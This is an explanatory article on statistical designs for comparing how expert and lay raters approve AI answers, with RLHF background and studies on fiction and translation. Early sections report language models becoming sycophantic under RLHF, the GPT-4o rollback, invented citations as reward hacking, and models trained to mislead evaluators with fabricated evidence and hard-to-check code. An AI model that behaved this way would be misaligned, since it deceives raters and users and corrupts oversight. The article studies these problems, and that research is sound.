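# Statistical designs for comparing approval across rater expertise levels

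## What does a difference in approval between experts and non-experts measure?

Developers of AI systems ask people to judge the systems' answers, both to compare the systems and to train them. A company may buy most of its ratings from crowdworkers and a few from doctors, lawyers or programmers, and these groups may well approve different answers. A study of approval across levels of expertise measures that difference and tries to explain it. If non-experts approve an answer that experts reject, the answer may be wrong in ways that non-experts don't notice. A system rated by non-experts could then get higher ratings without its answers becoming more accurate.

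An *item* is what a rater judges, usually a question with an AI system's answer, or a pair of answers to the same question. *Approval* is the rater's verdict that the answer is correct or good, or that it is the better of the two. *Correctness* is whether the answer is right, as far as a check independent of the raters can establish, though that check may itself be wrong. A *tier* is a group of raters at one level of expertise. The *approval gap* is the approval rate in one tier minus the rate in another. Here it is the lay rate minus the expert rate, so a positive gap means lay raters approve more often.

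Two more rates require knowing which answers are correct. The *true approval rate* is the share of correct answers that a rater or tier approves, and the *false approval rate* is the share of incorrect answers that they approve. Suppose 60 of 100 answers about drug interactions are correct. A rater who approves 51 of the correct answers and 24 of the 40 incorrect ones has a true approval rate of 0.85 and a false approval rate of 0.60.

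### How approval becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. They usually assume that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score for an answer and σ is the logistic function. Human preferences are also used to evaluate models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two models and pick the better reply, and companies advertise the resulting rankings.

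Correctness enters this chain only through the raters. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses invented references to illustrate this weakness. An answer with fake sources passes for one with real sources until somebody checks them, and checking takes so much work that the people who collect preference data leave it out.

What optimisation then does to the answers depends on what the raters happen to reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for an idealised version of RLHF with unlimited data. Take any yes-or-no trait of an answer, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and let p be the share of the original model's answers that have it. Under light training, the share changes by roughly

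β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it),

where β is the strength of the optimisation. The trait spreads if it earns more reward on average and recedes if it earns less. To see how often error earns more, the authors generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a user's mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts the agreeing answers scored higher. Picking the best-scoring of N sampled answers then produced more agreement with the mistake on those prompts as N grew, and less on the others. So training on approval does not always push towards error.

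Shapira and colleagues conjecture that part of the bias may come from raters who share the user's misconception and therefore prefer the answer that repeats it. If they are right, expertise should matter most on items where the user has a misconception, because a specialist is less likely to share it.

Something like this happened in a deployed product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic" (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025). The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its admission that the changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The Decoder reports that some experts had raised concerns about the model's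 style before the launch, but OpenAI went ahead because test results were positive.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for a measurement with human raters and a known right answer. It uses two benchmarks, a reading test called QuALITY and a programming test called APPS. In QuALITY, the model gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and a question with two possible answers, then picks one and argues for it. In APPS, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

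The team tuned Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They tried two reward models for reading. The task-specific reward was fitted to human verdicts on arguments of the same kind, and the general reward was fitted to Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a couple of their own simple tests. This crude reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

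Thirty-five evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Each benchmark supplied 250 questions. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, saw no question twice and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

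| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False approval rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The false approval rate rose by 24.1 points in reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. Wen and colleagues computed this rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain the rise. An error rate of 58.5% on a two-way choice is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

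Laziness does not explain it either. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), and between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors than before. The answers had changed. The reading model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for the wrong choice. The programs had become harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs now passed. When the team instead trained on correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions, correctness improved and false approval rose much less.

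Both models were small and are now several generations old. A more relevant limitation is that each task used only one tier of raters. The team recruited people with relevant experience and, during training, dropped careless raters and, for the reading task, those who blindly agreed with the model. This left 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. A less carefully selected group might well have started with a higher false approval rate. We can't tell from these data whether a stronger group would have resisted, and Wen and colleagues list raters of varying capability among the things they did not study.

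Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, have since found serious problems in the code for the training half of the experiment. In the reading task, the reward model received a question, two answers and an argument but not the story, so it could not tell a true argument from a plausible one. The language model was given only a few hundred tokens of each story. When the critics asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. Training on unanswerable questions could only teach the language model to give answers that sound right.

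The critics then re-ran the general-reward setting with a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and had Llama reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward rose too. When they truncated the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original finding therefore seems to depend on details of the setup that nobody has fully identified.

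The critics did not re-run the other two settings or repeat the human study. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults accounted for most of the effect in programming. The original team replied there that truncation is common in popular training software and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate supervisors with no time to check a long text.

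That reply does not justify the claim that *standard* RLHF misleads people, since the paper never mentioned these restrictions. But the human measurements are still valid. The evaluators had the passage and still approved many more wrong answers from one version of the model than from the other. A false approval rate therefore depends on both the raters and the answers, and it can change by 20 points while the raters stay the same.

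In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar split using a design that avoided that defect, since their chatbot could always see the facts. In their study, 200 people used a chatbot to shop for a product with a required feature. One version of the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the rater saw how the purchase turned out. In both cases the rater was another language model, not a human. The shoppers rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. On a scale of true benefit, where −1 meant buying a product without the required feature and 1 meant buying the cheapest suitable one, the versions scored −0.16 and 0.43. After the buyers learned what they had bought, the first version's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. Learning this one fact affected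 the ratings in a way that a difference in expertise might.

### Splitting approval into two rates

An approved answer is either correct or incorrect. Let C be the share of correct answers among the items. The correct answers that a tier approves then make up C × (true approval rate) of all items, and the incorrect ones make up (1 − C) × (false approval rate). Hence

approval = C × true approval rate + (1 − C) × false approval rate.

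*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits Rogan and Gladen (1978) with using this relation to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and researchers now apply it to language models that act as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge who calls every answer correct and so reports 100%, whatever share is actually correct. The same algebra works for pairs of answers if C is the share of pairs in which, say, the newer system's answer is actually better.

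In the reading results of Wen and colleagues, a small rise in approval under the task-specific reward hides a much larger loss of judgement. The error rate is C × (1 − true approval rate) + (1 − C) × false approval rate, where C is the share of answers that are correct. If C stays constant, half the sum of the changes in approval and error is the change in approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers. Subtracting the change in error from the change in approval and halving the result gives the change in approved right answers. Approval rose by 6.0 points and error by 15.6, so approved wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by about 4.8. In programming, almost the whole rise in approval came from wrong programs. These figures are approximate because correctness changed slightly.

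Now take three groups of raters and a set of items of which 60% are correct (C = 0.6). The numbers are invented.

| Raters | True approval rate | False approval rate | Approval | Share of approved answers that are correct | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 0.85 | 0.60 | 75% | 68% | 67% |
| Discerning experts | 0.85 | 0.25 | 61% | 84% | 81% |
| Merely stricter experts | 0.70 | 0.475 | 61% | 69% | 63% |

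The lay raters' approval rate is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.75. The discerning experts accept just as many correct answers but far fewer incorrect ones, so their approval rate is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.61. The stricter experts accept fewer answers of both kinds, and their approval rate is also 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.61. The gap is 14 points in both comparisons, but it reflects lay raters accepting errors that experts catch only in the first. In the second, the experts are simply stricter, and they judge answers correctly slightly less often than the lay raters do. Approval rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a study that reports only the gap has not shown that its experts notice anything the lay raters miss.

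The stricter experts' 61% approval rate is close to the true 60% only because their two kinds of error nearly cancel. In every 100 items, they reject 18 correct answers and approve 19 incorrect ones. Someone who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that these experts were well calibrated.

The true approval rate minus the false approval rate is a simple measure of how well raters tell right from wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the same quantity Youden's J, a standard summary of the quality of a test. It is 0.25 for the lay raters, 0.60 for the discerning experts and 0.225 for the stricter ones. (Statistical models can separate this discrimination from severity, the general tendency to withhold approval; a later section covers them.)

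J also determines how much approval a system gains when more of its answers are correct. If 10 more answers in every 100 become correct and the raters' two rates stay the same, approval rises by 10 × J points, which is 2.5 points with the lay raters and 6 with the discerning experts. If the system instead makes its wrong answers more persuasive, so that the false approval rate rises by 0.10, approval rises by 4 points with either group. That is more than the system gains from correctness with lay raters, but less than it gains with discerning experts.

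In principle, one can measure the two rates once and correct every later approval figure by solving the formula for C, but the result is unstable when J is small. With the lay raters, an error of one point in approval becomes an error of four points in C. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also notes that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes that those rates stay the same, which they did not for the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study.

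The gap also depends on the mix of items. The gap between lay raters and discerning experts grows from 14 to 28 points if only 20% of the answers are correct, and shrinks to 3.5 points if 90% are correct. The gap between lay raters and the stricter experts stays between 13 and 15 points across this range. A gap measured on one set of items therefore may not carry over to another, even with identical raters. A gap of zero also does not mean that the tiers judge equally well. Experts with a true approval rate of 0.95 and a false approval rate of 0.45 would approve 75% of the original items, the same share as the lay raters, while making far fewer mistakes.

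### Three questions for a study

The approval gap is the difference in approval rates between expertise tiers, and calculating it requires only the raters' verdicts. The gap is enough for a company that wants to know how its product will fare with different audiences, but it doesn't show which tier is right.

Determining whether one tier judges *better* is harder. It requires checking each item for correctness and having enough incorrect answers to estimate the false approval rate. If the system is nearly always right on the test set, the estimate of the true approval rate will be precise, but the estimate of the false approval rate, which matters most, will be very poor.

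A study may also ask which items the tiers disagree on. This information is needed to find answers that look right but aren't, and it can't be determined from each tier's approval total. Suppose each tier gives one verdict on each of 100 items, and lay raters approve 75 while experts approve 61. The tiers could disagree on as few as 14 items or as many as 64.

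## Who counts as an expert, and what else differs between the tiers?

A tier's approval rate depends on whom the researchers put in it. They can sort raters by credentials, by performance on questions with known answers, or by patterns they later find in the raters' judgements. These methods can produce quite different groups. For example, a dermatologist who rarely notices errors in AI answers about skin disease is an expert by credentials but may not be one by performance.

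### Credentials

A degree, licence or job title exists before the study starts, so the study's own data can't influence who counts as an expert. Sometimes the study is also about people who hold a particular credential. For example, a company that wants to know how doctors would rate its system needs a tier of doctors, including mediocre ones.

The usual error is to treat a credential as proof of skill at the rating task. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members in management research, and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, to sort research pitches into four grades. The correct grade was the standing of the journal that had published the work. The editors averaged 36.2% accuracy and the junior researchers 31.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. Majority votes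 were about equally accurate in both groups (41.6% and 40.8%). Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy.

Journal standing is only a proxy for quality, and the editors lacked much of what they normally rely on because the team had removed methods and results from the pitches. The study shows that a senior title can be a poor guide to performance on a particular rating task, but it doesn't show that editors are bad at their jobs.

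Established experts also differ widely from one another. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies in which specialists estimated uncertain quantities in their own fields and gave a range for each. A test at the 5% level rejected the claimed reliability of the ranges for 233 of the 320 experts. Colson and Cooke also cite a review of six expert panels in which the experts' rankings of each other matched experience and publication record but not performance. But giving reliable ranges is a different skill from spotting a wrong answer, so these proportions may not carry over to approval studies.

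### Seed questions

Researchers can instead test the raters with *seed questions*, also called calibration questions. The researchers know the answers, or will know them by the time of the analysis, but the experts don't have them to hand. Seed questions are central to the "classical model", a method that Roger Cooke and others developed for scoring experts and combining their estimates.

For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that she sees a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. If she is reliable, about one true value in ten should fall outside her range. Over ten questions, a reliable expert has a probability of 0.07 of missing three or more, 0.01 of missing four or more, and 0.002 of missing five or more. The model's statistical accuracy score is a similar probability that also takes the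 middle values into account. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could capture nearly every true value by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Analysts multiply the two scores and weight each expert's estimates by the product, giving zero weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

In one application, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species do to the Great Lakes. They also answered 13 seed questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, for which official figures appeared only after the interviews. Only two of the nine received any weight in the combined estimate.

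An approval study can score raters on AI answers whose correctness the researchers have already checked. A rater's score is Youden's J, the share of correct answers she approves minus the share of incorrect answers she approves. Raters who score above some threshold form the skilled tier, whatever their job titles.

Colson and Cooke warn against using general-knowledge questions as seeds, because experts do no better on them than other people and the scores don't predict performance on questions in the expert's field. Seeds from the right field can also mislead, because researchers will tend to pick answers that are easy to check, such as a stated drug dose. A rater who catches wrong doses may be no better than anyone else at catching poor clinical reasoning, but the researchers would still classify her as skilled.

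### Why sorting and scoring need different items

Seed scores also depend partly on luck. Suppose 100 equally skilled raters each judge 20 answers, with a 70% chance of judging any answer correctly. If the researchers call the best 25 raters "experts" and the worst 25 "novices", the experts will average about 83% on those answers and the novices about 57%. This 26-point difference comes entirely from luck, and on 20 new answers both groups will average about 70%.

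This is regression to the mean. Raters selected for extreme scores were, on average, lucky if they scored high and unlucky if they scored low, and that luck doesn't repeat. Scores also regress when raters really do differ in skill, but by less. If true skill varies among raters about as much as luck does, roughly half of a top scorer's lead will disappear on new items.

Researchers must therefore score raters on different items from those used to sort them into tiers. If items are scarce, researchers can sort raters on one half and score them on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. The same rule applies to dropping "unreliable" raters. Removing lay raters for their mistakes on the study's own items will make the lay tier look better than it is.

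Seed scores are worth collecting only if enough of the difference between raters persists. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call the view that none of it persists the "Random Expert Hypothesis". On this view, experts who did well did so by chance, and all experts should be weighted equally.

The evidence that Colson and Cooke review is against the idea that experts differ only by luck. Performance-weighted combinations did better than equally weighted ones in 31 of 33 studies when both were scored on the questions used to set the weights, and in 26 of 33 when both were scored on held-out seed questions. The two counts use different summary measures, so the drop from 31 to 26 is not a clean estimate of regression to the mean. But if the experts had differed only by luck, the weighted combinations would be unlikely to have done better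 so often on the held-out questions.

### Scoring expertise without known answers

Sometimes nobody can supply seeds, because nobody has an agreed answer. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a score for this situation, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio. They argue that an expert must treat different cases differently and similar cases alike. The ratio divides the first property by the second:

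CWS = discrimination between items ÷ inconsistency on the same item.

To calculate it, researchers have each rater judge every item at least twice. With numerical ratings, discrimination is usually the variance between items (the "mean square" of an analysis of variance), and inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same item.

Suppose a rater scores four answers from 1 to 10, on two occasions. She gives one correct answer 8 and then 9, the other correct answer 7 and then 8, and each of the two incorrect answers 2 and then 3. Her mean square between items is 20.5 and her mean square between repeats is 0.5, so her ratio is 41. A second rater would also have a ratio of 41 if he gave her high scores to the incorrect answers and her low scores to the correct ones, perhaps because the incorrect answers are longer and more fluent.

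A consistent judge can still be wrong, because the formula doesn't measure whether verdicts are correct. This is a serious weakness for approval studies, where the raters of most concern are those whom a polished style reliably persuades. In practice, raters may also remember their first verdict, which makes them look more consistent than they are. With yes-or-no verdicts, many raters will never contradict themselves over a short list, so their ratio will have a zero denominator.

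Weiss and Shanteau demonstrated the ratio on two studies, and in both it separated experts from non-experts. It did less well in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, in which Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the score. The ratio may have missed real expertise, or flying may teach people less about judging weather risk than one would think, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone. It is most useful for identifying raters who answer more or less at random.

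### Groups found in the judgements

Researchers can also collect the judgements first and then look for groups among the raters. This can reveal differences that don't follow job titles, such as a lay reader who judges like a critic. The usual mistake is to treat the groups as levels of skill, when they may reflect taste or which items each person saw.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, applied the method to fiction. They combined five public datasets, which together contained 1,471 stories, some by people and some by AI systems, and ratings from 101 readers. They computed 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, lexical diversity and variation in sentiment. For each reader, they trained a separate model to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, and recorded how heavily the model relied on each feature. They then used a clustering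 algorithm to divide the readers into two groups by these weights, without using any information about the readers' backgrounds.

The groups partly matched the lay-expert divide. Most lay readers were in one group, whose preferences depended on readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. Most critics and professional writers were in the other, whose preferences depended more on themes, rhythm and sentiment. Creative-writing students were spread across both.

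The trouble is that each dataset had its own readers, stories and rating scale. The table gives four of the five.

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | Share of comparisons that favoured the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses from public databases | BART-large, a small model | 58% |
| 10 creative-writing students | Five stories on one comic theme | 12 language models | 23% |
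| 6 literary experts | Synopses by the author Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

The expert readers compared AI texts with the work of accomplished authors, while the business students compared them with ordinary synopses. The business students might well have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too. The feature weights have a similar problem, because GPT-4's synopses were much more positive in sentiment than Pron's. Any reader who preferred Pron's synopses, for whatever reason, would appear to care about sentiment.

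Marco and colleagues take the pattern's appearance across such varied datasets as a sign that it is stable. That would be more convincing if the variation were unrelated to expertise. The creative-writing students are better evidence that the groups reflect more than the dataset, since they all judged stories on the same theme and still ended up in both groups. But each student rated only 13 stories, which is very little data for estimating 17 weights.

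The rule about separate items also applies here. A clustering algorithm looks for groups that differ, so a difference between them is expected on the data used to form them. The groups' match with the readers' backgrounds is informative because the algorithm did not use that information.

### Expertise comes with other differences

Expertise isn't randomly assigned, so specialists also differ from lay raters in education, age and income, and often in how the study treats them. A crowdworker may be paid a few cents per answer and earn less per hour by stopping to check a reference. A specialist may get an hourly fee, better tools and a personal request from a colleague. If the specialist then rejects more wrong answers, the cause could be her knowledge or the extra time she spent on each one.

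| Factor | What a study can do | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and interface | Use the same ones for every tier | Specialists may set a higher bar for "correct" |
| Time | Set one limit, or randomise short and long limits within each tier | How much of the time raters use |
| Web access and tools | Allow the same ones, or randomise access within each tier | How well raters search |
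| Pay | Offer the same rate, or randomise a bonus for accuracy | What the money is worth to each rater |
| Familiarity with AI text | Record it, or randomise a short briefing on typical AI errors | Habits from years of use |
| Motivation | Record signs of it, such as time spent | Most of it |

Adjusting for a recorded factor can remove part of the effect of expertise. This happens with time spent if specialists are quicker because they know where to look. The time *limit* is safe to adjust for, because the researchers set it.

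The validation of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, equalised some of these factors by including skilled non-experts with web access. If they still fail where specialists succeed, neither low general ability nor lack of access to information is enough to explain the gap, and specialised knowledge becomes a much more likely explanation. Motivation and search skill may still play a part.

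Gong and colleagues also partly equalised the conditions for their two groups, which used the same grading scheme on the same set of 120 pitches. But each editor judged 8 pitches and each junior researcher about 14.5, and the team excluded only juniors who spent less than a minute per pitch. That filter may have made the juniors look better and narrowed the gap between the groups.

Randomising a condition within a tier shows how much that condition affects ratings. In the business students' dataset, the experimenters randomised whether readers learned who had written a synopsis, and readers gave lower ratings when they knew an AI system had written it. An approval study could do the same with web access. Suppose (with invented numbers) that lay raters approve 60% of incorrect answers without the web and 45% with it, while experts approve 30% and 25%. A study that gave the web only to experts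 would report a difference of 35 points. Giving lay raters the web too would reduce that difference by 15 points, to 20.

The 15 points are a causal effect of web access on these lay raters. The remaining 20 points are the difference between lay raters and experts under equal conditions, so if a developer replaced its lay raters with experts recruited in the same way, and gave them the same conditions and similar items, the false approval rate should fall by about 20 points. This difference doesn't show that teaching lay raters the experts' subject would have the same effect, because the experts may always have been more careful people. To test that, researchers would have to randomise who receives the teaching, which is feasible for a two-hour course but hardly feasible for a medical degree.

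## What have studies found when experts and non-experts judged the same items?

Several teams have shown the same texts to experts and non-experts, and the non-experts have usually judged the AI's work more favorably. The size of the gap varies widely between studies. How the gap can be interpreted also varies, because only some of the studies had a way to check who was right.

### Fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how well AI systems could imitate 50 well-known authors, among them Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from American graduate creative writing (MFA) programmes, wrote imitations of up to 450 words each. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same prompt as the writers, which contained 20 sample passages by the author and a description of what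 the new passage should cover. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI text. For 30 living authors, the team also trained GPT-4o further (fine-tuned it) on the author's complete works, which produced another 90 pairs.

The same 28 writers then served as expert readers, though none of them judged their own texts. The lay readers were 516 college graduates recruited for the study through the website Prolific. For each pair, three experts and about 20 lay readers chose the better-written text without knowing who had written either. In a separate task, readers also saw the original author's passage and chose the text closer to it in style. The two tasks yielded 10,920 judgements. The table gives the results as odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals, where values above 1 favour the AI text.

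| AI text | Task | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Writing quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) |
| Prompted | Style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) |
| Fine-tuned | Writing quality | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If readers pick the AI text 70% of the time, its odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and the human text's odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 5.4, which is about the same as the 5.42 found for general readers' choices on the quality of fine-tuned text. With only two texts to choose from, this ratio is the square of the AI text's odds, so it makes the preference look stronger than the percentages do. Someone who mistook 5.42 for plain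 odds would conclude that general readers picked the AI text 84% of the time instead of about 70%.

When the results are converted back to percentages, general readers chose the fine-tuned text for quality 70% of the time and experts chose it 58% of the time, a gap of 12 points. For prompted text, the converted figures are about 57% and 27%, a gap of roughly 30 points. The 27% is approximate. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment with fewer lay judges and reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases, which would leave only 17% for the AI text.

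To test whether the groups differed, the team looked for an interaction between writer type (AI or human) and reader type (MFA-trained or general). If both groups favoured AI text to the same degree, dividing the general readers' odds ratio by the MFA-trained readers' odds ratio would give 1. For writing quality, the result is 1.82/0.13 = 14 with prompted text and 5.42/1.87 = 2.9 with fine-tuned text, and the interaction was significant in both cases (p < 0.0001). Both groups significantly preferred the fine-tuned text, but general readers preferred it by a clearly wider margin, a difference that could be missed by looking at each group's result separately.

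The experts also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of prompted text, κ was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. With fine-tuned text, the figures were 0.67 and 0.12. General readers leaned towards the AI overall but hardly agreed on which of its texts to prefer. If they pick the AI text 57% of the time, two of them will agree on about 51% of pairs by chance, and a κ of 0.08 corresponds to agreement on about 55%.

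Carelessness would lower agreement, but it doesn't explain why readers favoured the AI text. The team randomised the position of the texts, so readers who clicked at random would have chosen the AI text about half the time. If some of the 516 readers clicked at random, the attentive ones must have chosen the fine-tuned text more than 70% of the time. The team also required written reasons, and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had an AI system write their reasons.

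Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the groups gave different reasons. Lay judges mostly cited flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the inner life of the characters. Experts were also much more put off by text that Pangram, an AI detector, rated as machine-like. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which probably helps explain why the gap shrank. But the density of clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' preferences, so much of what the experts disliked about the prompted texts remains unidentified.

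The experts may have noticed bad writing that others missed, but there is no answer key for good writing to check this against. Their high agreement may reflect a shared eye for quality or what creative-writing programmes teach. The study's main weakness adds to the uncertainty, since the expert readers had written the human texts. None judged their own work, but they may well have favoured prose by people with the same training. A publisher who wants to know what will sell might reasonably care more about the general readers, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues consider closer to the book-buying public.

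### Machine translation

Translation is easier to check because a bilingual reader can point to where a translation misstates its source. In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the system's output and translations by professionals, and the researchers found no significant difference between the scores.

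In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) asked two professional translators and three non-experts to rank the same human and Microsoft translations, along with Google's. The non-experts were language-technology researchers who spoke Chinese natively and had advanced English, so they were not typical lay readers. The main analysis covers 299 sentences from 41 articles originally written in Chinese. The team used 3,873 pairwise judgements to calculate TrueSkill scores, which estimate each competitor's strength from the results of many contests.

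| Translation | Score from professionals | Score from non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google | −3.46 | −2.27 |

The professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's, a significant lead, while the non-experts put it 0.38 points ahead, which wasn't significant. Some of this difference could be noise, since haphazard rankings pull all the scores together. But the human lead over Microsoft was 63% smaller among non-experts, while the lead over Google was only 37% smaller. The non-experts could still recognise a poor translation quite well but had more trouble with a good one that contained subtle errors.

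This result rests on only two professionals, so even an interaction test can't establish much about professional translators in general. One significant lead and one non-significant lead also don't show that the leads differ. Agreement was low in both groups, though higher between the professionals (κ = 0.25) than among the non-experts (κ = 0.13). However, Toral and colleagues cite an earlier comparison across 11 languages that points the same way. Crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, and corrected very little when asked to edit them.

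The test sentences were also a problem for the parity claim. Half of the Chinese ones were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. On those sentences Microsoft's system scored slightly above the human translators, though not significantly. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, reused Toral and colleagues' rankings, so their comparison of experts and non-experts is not a replication. In their new experiment, professional translators compared the human and Microsoft translations for accuracy of meaning, either one sentence at a time or as whole articles.

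| What the professionals saw | Preferred Microsoft | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The professionals had no significant preference when they rated single sentences, just like Microsoft's crowd workers, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they rated whole articles. Microsoft's system, for example, gave a festival two different names in consecutive sentences, which a rater who sees only one of those sentences can't notice. A study can therefore miss a real difference in skill if it removes the evidence that experts would use. An approval study that shows specialists an isolated paragraph from a long medical answer may find no gap for the same reason.

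Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger comparison in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, using test sets from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual evaluation of machine translation. It covered 1,418 segments (mostly single sentences) for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English, each with ten translations, two or three of them by humans. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the translations on the same scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), with the surrounding document in view. There were 276 crowd workers for German and 70 for Chinese, and six professionals for each language pair.

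| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, best human | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| English to German, best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| English to German, weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |
| Chinese to English, best human | 5.09 | 4.34 | 0.75 |
| Chinese to English, best machine | 5.04 | 4.03 | 1.01 |
| Chinese to English, weakest machine | 4.83 | 3.89 | 0.94 |

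("Best" and "weakest" follow the professionals' scores.)

These scores help separate severity from discrimination. If the professionals had only been stricter, they would have taken roughly the same amount off every translation. In German they took almost nothing off the best human translation and more than a point off every machine translation, so strictness explains little of the gap. In Chinese strictness explains most of the gap, because the professionals took about 0.75 points off even the human translations and only 0.2 to 0.4 points more off the machine translations. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked a machine system first and one of the human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine system.

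The professionals may have recognised machine translation by its style and marked it down for that alone. To measure actual errors, Freitag and colleagues had six other professionals for each language pair mark up to five errors per segment and grade their severity. A major error usually counted 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so lower totals are better. For German, the best human translation averaged 0.75 points per segment and the best machine translation 2.02. For Chinese, the figures were 3.43 and 5.03. These raters also ranked every human translation above every machine translation.

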